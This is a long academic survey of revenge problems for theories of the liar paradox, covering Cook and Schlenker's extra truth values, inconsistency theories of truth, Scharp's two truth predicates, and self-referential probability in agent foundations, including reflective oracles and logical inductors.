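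One could respond by weakening the logic again. A paracomplete theorist who wants both rules for "paradoxical" would have to give up contraction, modus ponens, the inference from A to "A or B", or the rule that A follows from A. Murzi and Rossi think that this undermines the main attraction of such theories, that they restrict classical logic only where it causes trouble.

### Do the rules for "paradoxical" go together?

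Introduction resembles the fact that if a theory with enough arithmetic proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. Elimination is like the soundness principle, which Löb's theorem prevents a consistent theory from proving in full about itself. A critic may therefore suspect that the new paradoxes only repeat an old result.

Murzi and Rossi answer that "paradoxical" cannot be defined only by what the theory proves. In their example, Clark reasons in a paracomplete theory and believes that everything Lois says is paradoxical. He later proves that something she said obeys excluded middle. He should then conclude that his beliefs are absurd. Elimination lets him conclude this, but a claim about what the theory can prove would not.

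Clark's inference is reasonable, but it relies on trusting his theory, and in arithmetic, trusting a theory T takes one to a stronger theory T′. Suppose that "unparadoxical" records only what T can derive, and that we add elimination to get T′. Line 1 of the argument about τ uses elimination, so it is a derivation in T′. The introduction rule for T doesn't apply to it, so line 2 fails. A defender can then introduce a new word for what T′ can derive, and so on.

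Murzi and Rossi object that such a hierarchy has the faults of Tarski's. If Clark and Lois each call everything the other says paradoxical, no assignment of levels lets each remark apply to the other. Field has said that the levels in his own theory do much less harm to our reasoning than levels of truth would. His point has some force here too, because we use "true" to endorse what people say about any subject, whereas "paradoxical" in this technical sense has a narrower use. But non-classical theorists need some such word to say where classical reasoning is safe, so they cannot dismiss the problem altogether.

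Lucas Rosenblatt rejects the rules in *Paradoxicality Without Paradox* (2023). He argues that they are less natural than they look, and that a non-classical theory can express an adequate notion of paradoxicality without becoming trivial. Luca Incurvati and Julian Schlöder also replied to the argument in 2023. In the abstract of the talk *Revenge* (2021), Murzi answers that Rosenblatt in effect splits paradoxicality into fragments, much as Tarski did with truth.

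The argument uses two rules, introduction and elimination, whereas Bacon's theorem uses only the restricted T-schema, which corresponds to elimination. Suppose that a paraconsistent theorist keeps elimination and drops introduction. Lines 1 and 3 still hold, so she can prove "not τ". It follows that τ is true or τ is not unparadoxical. The first alternative leads to absurdity, so τ is not unparadoxical. She thus denies that τ is unparadoxical although, by line 1, τ meets the condition for being so. Her classification is incomplete, like the classical theorist's, but not trivial. Bacon's theorem also leads to contradiction if we add a rule for introducing "healthy". So the two arguments give no reason to prefer either classical logic or its rivals.

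In a 2026 paper, Camila Gallovich and Rosenblatt survey accounts of what "paradoxical" means. For Kripke, a paradoxical sentence has no truth value in any fixed point, while Murzi and Rossi's notion depends on what a theory can derive. Wright discusses the sentence "If this sentence is true, then the continuum hypothesis is true". In a paracomplete theory, assuming excluded middle for this sentence yields a proof of the hypothesis, so a careful theorist will not make that assumption. Yet the sentence is not paradoxical in Murzi and Rossi's sense, since the hypothesis is not absurd. On Kripke's definition, with the material conditional, the sentence is paradoxical if the hypothesis is false, and it is true if the hypothesis is true. So neither definition gives the theorist a word that she can now apply to every sentence for which she should avoid classical reasoning.

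## Growing languages and inconsistent concepts

Roy Cook treats new liar sentences as evidence about language, whereas most theorists treat them as objections to answer. In *Embracing Revenge* (2007) he proposed that each new way of classifying liars adds a truth value, and that this process has no end. Philippe Schlenker reached a similar view independently. Other philosophers also expect revenge to recur, but attribute it to the concept of truth, whose rules they think are inconsistent.

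### A new truth value for each liar

In English we can say that λ is something other than true, but in Kripke's language we cannot. Schlenker (2010), in *Super Liars*, treats "something" in this phrase as a quantifier over truth values. Its domain, like that of other quantifiers, can vary with context. It may contain only true and false, or other values as well.

Schlenker uses ordinals as truth values. Let 1 be true and 0 be false.

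1. Suppose that 1 and 0 are the only values. Let L₁ be the sentence "L₁ has a value other than true". With this domain, L₁ is just the simple liar, and neither value fits it. So we add a third value, 2, and give it to L₁. This does the work of Kripke's ½.
2. We can now say that L₁ has a value other than true, with "a value" ranging over 0, 1 and 2. This remark repeats the words of L₁ but has a larger domain, so it can be true. The larger domain also gives us a new sentence, L₂, which says of itself that it has a value other than true among 0, 1 and 2. If L₂ has value 1, it is wrong about itself. If it has value 0 or 2, it is right about itself and should have value 1. So we add a fourth value, 3, and give it to L₂.
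3. With 3 in the domain, we can truly say that L₂ has a value other than true. We can also form L₃, which has none of the values 0 to 3, and so gets the value 4.

L₂ is the exclusion-negation liar μ under another name. It has no possible value in Kripke's construction because that construction has only three values.

Each domain yields a different negation. The table gives a simple version, in which a value outside the domain stays as it is.

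| Value of A | A is other than true, among 0 and 1 | among 0 to 2 | among 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The table doesn't force L₁ to have the value 2, since 3 and 4 would also be consistent. This fits a result in Schlenker's *Reasoning about the Liar*, where he refines Kripke's method and finds several fixed points. One imitates Kripke's least fixed point, while another gives every such liar its own value.

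The steps continue beyond the finite numbers. A liar whose domain contains all the finite values gets the value ω, and continuing in this way gives as many truth values as there are ordinals. Schlenker's fixed points exist only for a language whose sentences form a set. A language with a separate negation for every ordinal would have too many sentences to form a set, so his result covers each stage of the growth but not all the stages together.

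Tourville and Cook give a general recipe for revenge sentences in *Embracing the technicalities* (2016). For any collection Δ of extra truth values, they generalize "This sentence is either false or meaningless" to "This sentence is either false or has a value in Δ". The new sentence cannot consistently be true, be false or have a value in Δ, so it needs another value.

This makes the concept of a truth value indefinitely extensible. As Beall explains the term, a concept is indefinitely extensible if some rule, applied to any definite collection of things that fall under it, produces a further thing that falls under it. The concept of an ordinal is the standard example. For any set of ordinals, some ordinal is greater than all of them, so no set contains every ordinal.

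The new values would be of little interest if they were just labels for troublesome sentences. According to Cook's *What is a Truth Value And How Many Are There?* (2009), truth values stand for the relations that can hold between language and the world. This is plausible for the value 2, which L₁ has because nothing settles whether it is true or false. It is less clear what relation the value 17 represents that the value 16 does not. The two values differ in the tables, since some negation turns a sentence with value 16 into a truth and leaves one with value 17 unchanged, but that is a difference in how we can talk about the sentences.

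Cook's other motive is the view that whatever seems expressible should be expressible if at all possible. Tourville and Cook concede that the earlier formal languages, including Cook's, fell well short of this. They replace those languages with a richer one and prove a strong result about how much it can express.

### A liar about every value

Let E be the sentence "E has a value other than true", where "a value" covers every value in every possible extension of the language. If E is true, it has a value other than true. If E has any other value, then what it states is the case, so it is true. We cannot avoid the contradiction by adding a new value for E, because "a value" already covers any value we might add.

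Cook has to deny that any sentence expresses this. According to Horsten's *Revenge of the Liar*, a review of the collection in which Cook's proposal appeared, Cook thinks there is no absolute notion of having one of the extra values. A speaker who says "any of the extra values" means those available at some stage.

In *Extendability and Paradox* (2018), Geoffrey Hellman and Cook use the difference between using and mentioning an expression to explain why speakers of a language at level α cannot express negations from higher levels. An English speaker may be able to spell out a Hungarian sentence without being able to say what it means. Similarly, speakers at level α can describe higher negations because their language contains set theory, but to say that a sentence is not true in the sense of one of those negations, they would have to use the negation. Release normally takes us from mentioning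 a sentence to using it, but only in a language that contains the sentence, and a language at level α does not contain the higher negations.

Hellman and Cook also consider a weaker version of E that speakers can state. We add to a language an operator that covers every negation the language can describe, whether or not it can use them. The liar we build from this operator has no value at the original level, but it gets one in a much later language that can use all those negations. That language can describe further negations, so the process repeats as before, but with larger jumps.

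If nobody can state E, then nobody can state Cook's theory in full generality by saying "Every liar gets a value in some extension", because this sentence also quantifies over all extensions. Contextualists have the same trouble when they quantify over all contexts. Hellman and Cook respond by using modal words instead. Hellman had already done this for sets, saying that for any universe of sets there could be a larger one, without speaking of a totality of all sets. The corresponding claim about language is that, necessarily, for any language there could be a richer one. This claim is general without assuming that all possible languages form a totality.

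The modal formulation expresses the growth of language well, but it may allow a new liar. Let M be the sentence "There could not be a language in which M is true", and suppose that M keeps this meaning in every language that contains it. If there could be a language in which M is true, M would be true there even though what it says is not the case. So there could not be such a language. This is what M says, yet M is true in no possible language. Cook would presumably reply that "could" lacks the unrestricted sense that M needs, but then "could" also lacks that sense in his own general claim.

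Horsten observes that theorists who welcome strengthened liar reasoning probably need something like Field's response to it. Hellman and Cook say that they took their answer to E from Field. Field has no strongest determinately operator, and Cook has no strongest negation. Cook has the advantage of being able to say that each liar in the series has a value other than true, whereas Field can say only that it is not determinately true, at some level of determinateness. But neither can say of all the liars at once what he says of each one.

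*Indefinite Extensibility in Natural Language* accepts that language grows but regards giving up bivalence as too great a sacrifice. Its argument uses predicates instead of liar sentences. Let S be any definable set of English predicates, and let H be the predicate "is a predicate in S that is not true of itself". If H were in S, it would be true of itself if and only if it was not. So H is an English predicate outside S, and no definable set contains all English predicates. The argument uses classical logic, so it needs no extra truth values.

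The paper also raises a difficulty that affects Cook and Schlenker. English has only as many strings of words as there are whole numbers, so if there are more meanings than any set can contain, many of them must share the same words. The paper concludes that a phrase like "some level of language" changes its meaning from level to level, and that adding numerals cannot remove the ambiguity because we would run out of numerals. Schlenker's theory fits this conclusion, since the single phrase "something other than true" can express every negation in his series as its domain grows.

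The paper restates generalizations that seem to need an unrestricted "all" as claims about what concepts entail. It reads "All ordinals are transitive" (every member of an ordinal is also a subset of it) as the claim that the concept of an ordinal entails being transitive, which does not refer to all ordinals at once. Cook could likewise say that the concept of a language entails being extensible. But we would then need to know what entailment between concepts is, and whether a liar sentence can be built with it.

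### What speakers accept

Matti Eklund also thinks that strengthened liar reasoning reveals a limit of every language and shows how to extend the language coherently. But he is better known for another explanation of the paradox, on which the ordinary meaning of "true" involves principles that cannot all be correct. Inconsistency theorists of this kind conclude that some of these principles are false, even though they are part of understanding the word, unlike Priest, who concludes that some contradictions are true.

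Theorists who hold that the concept of truth is inconsistent disagree about what speakers accept. Charles Chihara's "The Semantic Paradoxes: A Diagnostic Investigation" (1979) is usually credited with the inconsistency view, although Chihara traced it to Tarski. In his example, a club adopts the rule that a person may join if and only if she is the secretary of a club that she may not join. The rule works well until the club hires a secretary who works for no other club. Under the rule, she may join if and only if she may not. The members understood their rule, and nothing about the secretary is mysterious, but the rule can't be applied to her consistently. For Chihara, the T-schema is a similar convention. Speakers accept it when they learn "true", and it works until someone applies it to a liar sentence.

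Eklund argues in "Inconsistent Languages" (2002) that anyone who understands "true" is disposed to accept the principles that lead to the liar paradox, but can resist this disposition after seeing the paradox. On his view, "true" means whatever comes closest to making those principles correct.

According to Beall's summary, Douglas Patterson thinks that competent speakers process English in accord with an inconsistent theory, and that understanding a language can be a relation to a false theory. His view does not require speakers to hold any opinion about the principles. If a logician gives up capture, then for Chihara she has abandoned a convention that other speakers follow, for Eklund she still feels its pull, and for Patterson her mind still uses it whenever she hears the word "true".

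All three views explain why the liar argument is so persuasive and why each solution seems to miss something, since each gives up principles we never stop finding natural. They don't explain what to say about λ. Horsten complains that Patterson never indicates which instances of the T-schema he takes to be true. He adds that it is no surprise if Patterson's view is immune to revenge, since it contains no theory of the liar. Eklund's idea that "true" has the closest available meaning gives a partial answer, but it leaves open which meaning that is. If that meaning obeys classical logic, it must violate capture or release, and Bacon's theorem applies to any attempt to say exactly where.

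### Scharp's two replacements

Kevin Scharp accepts that truth is an inconsistent concept and proposes to replace it. Scharp (2007), in *Alethic vengeance*, argues that most proposed solutions to the paradox create new ones, and according to Beall he concludes that the rules for truth are constitutive of the concept but nonetheless invalid. Scharp (2013), in *Replacing Truth*, develops the replacement as an axiomatic theory of two predicates:

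- Descending truth obeys release: if "A" is descending true, then A.
- Ascending truth obeys capture: if A, then "A" is ascending true.

The logic is classical. Each predicate has its own liar sentence, which behaves as λ does in a classical theory that keeps only release or only capture.

Let δ be the sentence "δ is not descending true". If δ were descending true, then by release it would not be. So δ is not descending true, which is δ itself. δ is therefore provable, but not descending true.

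Let α be the sentence "α is not ascending true". If α held, then by capture it would be ascending true, which contradicts α. This refutes α, so α is ascending true.

Scharp also links the predicates with an axiom that a sentence is descending true if and only if its negation is not ascending true. It follows that δ, α and their negations are all ascending true, and that none of them is descending true. Descending truth leaves gaps, as in K3, and ascending truth allows gluts, as in LP, but the logic of the theory remains classical. Scharp calls a sentence safe if the two predicates agree about it, as they do about "Snow is white".

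In the introduction to a 2010 draft of the book, Scharp says he is not trying to persuade anyone to stop using the word "true". Only people who want to explain thought or language need the replacements. Physicists did something similar with mass. Relativity distinguishes a body's mass at rest from a quantity that increases with its speed, but an engineer designing a bridge can ignore the difference.

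Scharp claims that his two predicates can replace truth without giving rise to paradoxes. He also argues that we should be able to state a theory of truth in the languages it describes, without a metalanguage. His theory does well by the standards of earlier revenge arguments. It classifies δ and α as ascending true and not descending true, and we can state this classification in the language that contains them. However, the theory proves δ, which it also classifies as unsafe, as Bacon's theorem would lead us to expect.

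Whether this is acceptable depends on what the predicates are for. Horsten objected that the two concepts in Scharp's original proposal are too weak, because we could consistently add further intuitive principles to each. The theory in the book has more axioms, so this objection has less force against it. But we still cannot add some desirable principles, such as the rule that whatever the theory proves is descending true, since the theory proves δ. This is a simple case of a theorem by Richard Montague.

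Suppose again that someone who trusts a witness says "Everything she said is true". If he means ascending truth and she said that the gate was open, his hearers cannot infer that it was. If he means descending truth, they can infer it, but he cannot use the phrase to endorse someone who has asserted δ, even though he can prove that she was right. Scharp can answer that witnesses rarely assert δ, and that we can use either predicate when everything someone said is safe. This is a good answer for ordinary testimony, but not for a book about truth. Someone who agrees with every line of Scharp's book cannot truly say that everything in it is descending true. He can say that everything in it is ascending true, but that would not commit him to any of it.

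The same problem affects assertion. If we should assert only descending truths, Scharp should not assert δ, which is a theorem of his theory. If we may assert any ascending truth, we may assert α, which he can refute. He can say that we may assert whatever we can prove, but then neither replacement for truth sets the standard for assertion, as truth was supposed to do.

Mark Pinder argues in "A Revenge Problem Without the Concept of Truth" (2015) that Scharp's approach faces a revenge problem after all. Eklund, in a symposium paper on Scharp's book, distinguishes three parts of Scharp's view: that truth is inconsistent, that it must therefore be replaced at least for theoretical purposes, and that ascending and descending truth should replace it. The second part needs its own argument, because a concept can involve a false principle and still pick out something worth studying. On Eklund's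 own account, "true" still has a meaning, the one that comes closest to satisfying all its principles.

Scharp also needs a theory of the ordinary word "true", because people will go on using it. He holds that whether a sentence containing "true" is correct depends on the context of the person assessing it. Roughly, someone who interprets "true" as descending truth should accept λ, because λ then means the same as δ, and someone who interprets it as ascending truth should reject λ, because λ then means the same as α. This explains why we find both verdicts on λ convincing. But it makes Scharp a relativist about ordinary truth. Sagi thought contextualists were committed to this position, which many of them would rather avoid.

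## Agents that assign probabilities to their own beliefs

Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized reasoners, encounter the liar paradox when they model agents that reason about themselves. An agent that plans ahead must predict its own later choices, and one that considers rewriting itself must judge whether the new version will reach reliable conclusions. Such agents therefore need a language with sentences about their own beliefs. If the language also contains arithmetic, diagonalization produces sentences whose truth depends on how strongly the agent believes them.

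Such sentences also turn up in ordinary situations. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2016) adapts an example in which Alice is hoping for a promotion. Her boss promotes only people who seem to lack confidence, and Alice is no good at pretending. She will get the promotion exactly if her degree of belief that she will get it is below ½, so confidence and doubt would both prove wrong. In another of Campbell-Moore's examples, a yoga student will manage a handstand exactly if she believes to degree ½ or more that she will. Confidence and doubt would both prove right here, much as the truth-teller *k* can consistently be either true or false.

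### Caie's problem

Let H be the sentence "My probability for H is below ½". Michael Caie used sentences like H in 2013 to question whether rational degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. Let Pr(A) be the probability that an agent gives to A. Suppose that the agent is coherent, so that its probabilities obey the usual laws and it gives the same probability to sentences that it knows to be equivalent. Suppose also that it knows its own probabilities exactly. If Pr(A) = 0.3, it is certain of this, meaning that it gives probability 1 to the sentence "Pr(A) = 0.3".

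1. Suppose that Pr(H) is below ½. The agent is then certain that its probability for H is below ½. That is H itself, so Pr(H) = 1, which contradicts the supposition.
2. Suppose that Pr(H) is ½ or more. The agent is then certain that its probability for H is not below ½. So it is certain of "not H", and Pr(H) = 0, which again contradicts the supposition.

So the agent cannot give H any probability. Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that a rational person in Alice's position should never believe that her promotion depends on her doubts in this way. That answer does not work for H, because arithmetic proves that H is equivalent to "My probability for H is below ½".

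Caie concluded that a rational agent may have to be incoherent. Philosophers often defend coherence by arguing that incoherent beliefs are needlessly inaccurate. We can measure a probability's inaccuracy by squaring its distance from 1 if the sentence is true, or from 0 if it is false. Caie argued that the agent should consider only how inaccurate its beliefs would be if it adopted them, since adopting them helps to settle whether H is true. If it gives ½ to H and ½ to "not H", H is false and the total inaccuracy is ¼ + ¼ = ½. No coherent choice does better, but giving ½ to H and 1 to "not H" still leaves H false and lowers the total to ¼.

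Campbell-Moore thinks this result counts against Caie's way of measuring accuracy. She shows that the same standard can require an agent to have negative degrees of belief or to treat logically equivalent sentences differently, and that what it requires depends on the choice of inaccuracy measure. She proposes instead that the agent judge the accuracy of possible beliefs using its current beliefs.

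Caie also criticized an argument by van Fraassen. As Mahtani (2014) explains in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, the argument starts from the idea that it is good for degrees of belief to match the frequency of truths. Nobody can achieve this for H taken by itself, because the frequency would have to be 1 or 0, but a probability of 1 makes H false and a probability of 0 makes it true.

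Caie's problem assumes that the agent knows the exact value of every probability, but a much weaker assumption can also lead to a contradiction. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, consider the principle that if an agent is certain of A, it is certain that it is certain of A. They combine this principle with the laws of probability and a rule that the agent is certain of whatever the theory proves. Let G be the sentence "My probability for G is below 1".

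1. Suppose that Pr(G) = 1. By the principle, the agent is certain that its probability for G is 1. So it is certain that G is false, and Pr(G) = 0. This contradicts the supposition.
2. So Pr(G) is below 1, which is what G says.
3. We have now proved G, so by the rule Pr(G) = 1. This contradicts line 2.

This is the reductio argument about λ with "certain" in place of "true". The rule at line 3 plays the role of capture. Cieśliński and colleagues point out that it applies there only because the introspection principle is an axiom of the theory, which makes the agent certain of the principle too. The argument does not rule out an agent that satisfies the principle without being certain that it does.

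### Introspection with a small error

In "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász kept coherence and weakened introspection, an idea they developed at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In an excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), they object that a language with truth-value gaps has no predicate for testing whether a sentence has a gap, and that a great many harmless sentences about the language itself have one. They thought that intermediate probabilities would lose much less, since we already have to treat most meaningful claims as only probable.

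Their reflection schema says that for every sentence A and all rational numbers *a* and *b*:

if *a* < Pr(A) < *b*, then Pr("*a* < my probability for A < *b*") = 1.

If an open interval contains the agent's probability for A, the agent is therefore certain that it does. It can know this probability to within any margin above zero without knowing it exactly. The main theorem is that for any consistent theory in a language without the phrase "my probability", some coherent Pr for the language with that phrase added assigns probability 1 to every sentence of the theory and satisfies the schema for every sentence, including sentences about Pr.

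*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* sketches the proof.

1. Take any coherent probability function F that is certain of the theory. List every true statement about F of the form "the probability of A is between *a* and *b*", with *a* and *b* themselves excluded.
2. Collect all the coherent functions that are certain of the theory and of everything on the list. There is at least one, since we can take a model of the theory and interpret "my probability" in it as F.
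3. This gives each function F its own collection. If some function belongs to its own collection, it is certain of every open interval that contains one of its own probabilities, as the schema requires.
4. A theorem by the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that there is such a function, as long as the collections are suitably shaped and do not change abruptly as F changes.

Line 4 needs the intervals to be open. Suppose a sequence of functions gives A the probabilities 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so that their limit gives A exactly ½. Any open interval that contains ½ also contains all but finitely many of these numbers. But all of them are below ½ and their limit is not, so a schema that always demanded certainty about "below ½" or "not below ½" would change abruptly at the limit. Kripke's proof that fixed points exist relies on monotonicity, whereas the proof that Pr exists relies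 on continuity and gives no method for computing Pr.

We can now calculate the probability of H.

1. If Pr(H) were below ½, the agent would be certain that it was below ½. That is H, so Pr(H) would be 1.
2. If Pr(H) were above ½, the agent would be certain that it was above ½, and so that H was false. Pr(H) would then be 0.
3. So Pr(H) = ½.

Neither of the first two arguments applies when the agent's probability for H is exactly ½. The agent is certain that this probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but it gives only probability ½ to the claim that this probability is below ½, since that claim is H. The same reasoning works for other thresholds, so the agent gives probability 0.3 to "My probability for this sentence is below 0.3".

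Since Pr(H) is exactly ½, H is false, but the agent cannot conclude this. If it were certain that Pr(H) was exactly ½, it would be certain that H was false, and Pr(H) would be 0.

### Certainty about something false

If Pr(G) were below 1, the agent would be certain of that. But G is the claim that Pr(G) is below 1, so Pr(G) would be 1. Pr(G) is therefore 1, and the agent is wrongly certain that it is below 1. Classical theories that keep capture and drop release have the same odd feature, since they assert both that λ is true and "not λ".

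The agent's mistake is infinitely small. By the schema, the agent is also certain that its probability for G is above 0.9, above 0.99, and above every other rational number less than 1. No ordinary number is below 1 and above all of these. *reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent Pr that satisfies the schema gives probability 0 to the ordinary interpretation of arithmetic. All its probability goes to non-standard models, which contain numbers larger than every ordinary whole number, and therefore positive fractions smaller than every ordinary positive fraction.

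The proof uses countable additivity, which implies that if each claim in an infinite list has probability 1, so does the claim that they all hold. Without this law, the agent can be certain of each claim and still doubt that they all hold, and some measure on the standard interpretations satisfies a version of the schema. Cieśliński and colleagues find a similar problem in their own infinitely additive system. It is consistent, but they adapt McGee's argument about the Friedman–Sheard theory to show that it too cannot be interpreted over the ordinary numbers alone.

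Three natural ways to strengthen the schema fail:

- **Closed intervals.** We might require that if *a* ≤ Pr(A) ≤ *b*, the agent is certain of this. Since Pr(H) = ½, the agent would then be certain that its probability for H was at least ½, so it would give H probability 0.
- **The converse.** We might require that whenever the agent is certain that its probability for A lies strictly between two numbers, it does. G refutes this, because the agent is certain that its probability for G is below 1.
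- **Certainty about the schema.** We might require the agent to be certain that it is coherent and satisfies the schema. It could then repeat the calculation for H, become certain that its probability for H was exactly ½, and conclude that H was false.

A weaker converse holds. If the agent gives a probability above 0 to the claim that its probability for A lies between *a* and *b*, endpoints included, then its probability for A is in that range.

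The third failure matters most for the project that motivated the work. By Löb's theorem, an agent that trusts only what it can prove cannot prove in general that its own proof system is sound, so it has trouble trusting a successor that reasons the same way. Reflective probabilities seemed to offer a way around this, but an agent that satisfies the schema cannot be certain that it does, so it cannot be certain in general that a successor built like itself would either. Christiano and his co-authors left open whether an agent could satisfy some weaker principle and be certain that it does.

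### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, apply a similar idea to programs that predict other programs. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. In this case, programs can toss coins and ask an oracle questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than *q*?", where M may itself consult the oracle. For programs that always output 0 or 1, the oracle is reflective if it always answers yes when the probability is greater than *q* and no when it is less. When the probability is exactly *q*, it may answer at random.

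We can try to make the oracle wrong by writing a program N that queries it about N's own output. N queries whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

1. If N outputs 1 with a probability greater than ½, the oracle always answers yes. N then always outputs 0.
2. If N outputs 1 with a probability less than ½, the oracle always answers no. N then always outputs 1.
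3. So N outputs 1 with probability ½, and the oracle has to answer its question by tossing a fair coin.

The oracle's answers about N are random only when the threshold is exactly ½. If another program asks whether the probability is greater than 0.499, the oracle always answers yes, and for 0.501 it always answers no. If the oracle had to answer the question at ½ without randomizing, N would make its answer wrong, as in the usual proof that no program can predict the behaviour of every program.

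The random answers are useful in game theory. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If either player made a predictable choice, the other would exploit it, so the only stable outcome is for both to choose at random. Players who use a reflective oracle to predict each other can reach this outcome, because the oracle may answer at random when a player is indifferent between the two choices.

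*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this work. The problem is to find a class of strategies in which each player gives some probability to the strategies the others actually use. This is hard because the players are all predicting one another. Reflective oracles provide such a class for every computable game. The strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a program can find each answer by making a guess and revising it finitely many times, though it may have no way to determine whether a guess is final. The class includes strategies that approach an equilibrium even when the players do not know which game they are playing.

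### Logical inductors

Agents that satisfy the reflection schema are certain of every logical consequence of their theory, but no computer could have that certainty. Logical inductors, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, are programs that assign probabilities to mathematical sentences day by day while they are still searching for proofs. We can think of each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the sentence is true. A program is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits at its prices.

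For each day *n*, let χ*ₙ* be the sentence "On day *n*, the inductor's probability for χ*ₙ* is below ½". *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the inductor's probability for χ*ₙ* on day *n* converges to ½ as *n* increases. If another threshold replaces ½ in the sentences, the probabilities converge to that threshold.

Any other behaviour would give a trader unlimited profits. If the price of χ*ₙ* were below 0.4 on infinitely many days, the sentence would be true on each of them, and a trader who bought tickets on those days would make at least 0.6 on each ticket. If the price were above 0.6 on infinitely many days, the sentence would be false on those days, and she could profit by selling. She would also like to buy when the price is slightly below ½ and sell when it is exactly ½, but the definition allows only strategies that vary continuously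 with the price, and these cannot switch from buying to selling at an exact value.

The 2017 paper compares χ*ₙ* to the paradox of the unexpected hanging, in which a judge tells a prisoner that he will hang on a day when he does not expect it. But χ*ₙ* is a statement about what a program does on a certain day, so its truth is not paradoxical, and anyone with enough time can check it by running the program. The inductor can do this later, so its probability for χ₁₀₀ eventually approaches 1 or 0. This resembles the contextualist account of λ, on which a speaker can settle in a later context what she could not settle in the earlier one. The shift is less controversial here, because the sentence mentions the day and keeps the same meaning.

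### Ranges and revisions

Campbell-Moore instead adapts existing theories of truth to probability. In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* and in her thesis, she extends Kripke's construction to a language with a probability predicate. Some sentences then get only a range of probabilities. In the least fixed point, the range for H is the whole interval from 0 to 1, and the sentence "The probability of H is below ½" is neither true nor false.

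This changes the principle of introspection, which is usually that if the probability of A is at least *r*, then the agent is certain that it is. Campbell-Moore, following Johannes Stern, restates it with a truth predicate, on which if "The probability of A is at least *r*" is true, then the agent is certain of that sentence. This form is consistent because, for H and the threshold ½, neither the sentence nor its negation is true, so the principle does not require certainty about either. This solution, which she prefers to the schema with open intervals, allows exact introspection wherever there is a fact to know, but it gives up some laws of probability. For example, "λ or not λ" no longer has probability 1. The solution also has the limits of Kripke's theory, in which speakers cannot truly say that a sentence is neither true nor false.

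She also develops a version that uses van Fraassen's supervaluations, where an agent's state is a set of probability functions. The agent is certain of a sentence only if every function in the set gives it probability 1. Some philosophers already describe people this way when the evidence is too poor to support exact numbers. Campbell-Moore sees a new argument for this view, because it extends easily to sentences about their own probability and the traditional view does not.

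Her third approach keeps classical logic and the ordinary laws of probability, and uses a revision sequence like Gupta and Belnap's. In one version, the probability of a sentence at each stage is the fraction of earlier stages at which it held. The table applies this rule to H and G, starting from a probability of 0.

| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
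| Probability of H | 0 | 1 | ½ | ⅓ | ½ | ⅖ |
| Does H hold? | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Probability of G | 0 | 1 | ½ | ⅔ | ¾ | ⅘ |
| Does G hold? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The probability of H approaches ½ and that of G approaches 1, the values the reflection schema requires. G holds at every finite stage after stage 1. But if its probability at stage ω is the limit of its earlier probabilities, that probability is 1, and G fails at ω. The drawback of this approach is that the sequence never reaches an interpretation that we can single out as correct.

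*Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (Bowen 2021) recommends suspending judgment about sentences like H instead of looking for the right probability. This is a reasonable response to H, but it leads to a new paradox of the kind that Wright constructed for rejection. The paradox arises when an agent that knows its own attitudes considers the sentence "I reject this sentence or suspend judgment about it". If the agent accepts the sentence, it knows that it neither rejects it nor suspends judgment about it, so it should reject it. If the agent rejects the sentence or suspends judgment about it, it knows that the sentence is correct, so it should accept it.

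### Has Tarski's limit returned?

Christiano and his co-authors suggested that Tarski's theorem holds, in a sense, only because certainty requires infinite precision, and that an agent can overcome the liar paradox by accepting an infinitely small error. H supports this suggestion. Whereas Kripke's speakers cannot truly say anything that distinguishes λ from a truth, the reflective agent can specify its probability for H to any desired precision, in one language and without a hierarchy.

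There is still a revenge problem. The agent cannot accept the exact truth about H, and if we gave it a term that it knew to denote its exact probabilities, Caie's contradiction would return. A defender of Kripke can reply that "ungrounded" belongs to the mathematics of his model and not to the language he was modelling, but that reply doesn't work here because the agent's phrase "my probability for H" is supposed to denote the exact value of Pr(H). A better defence is that agents rarely need exact values. They do need them at ties, where the smallest difference decides what to do, and those are exactly the points where a reflective oracle has to answer at random.

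The claim about infinite precision is less convincing when applied to the agent's certainty about the schema. The schema already tolerates small errors in each probability, yet the agent still cannot be certain that it satisfies the schema. This limit resembles Gödel's and Löb's results about what a theory can prove about itself.

Tarski's limit also applies in full if we ask for a probability function that the language can define, instead of adding "my probability" as a new expression. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves that no formula of arithmetic can define a probability function of the kind that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir introduced, which gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. No formula can even approximate one to within a quarter, because that formula could be used to define arithmetical truth. It would separate the true sentences of arithmetic, which have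 probability 1, from the false ones, which have probability 0. A logical inductor avoids this result because, even in the limit, it gives probabilities between 0 and 1 to arithmetical sentences that its axioms neither prove nor refute.
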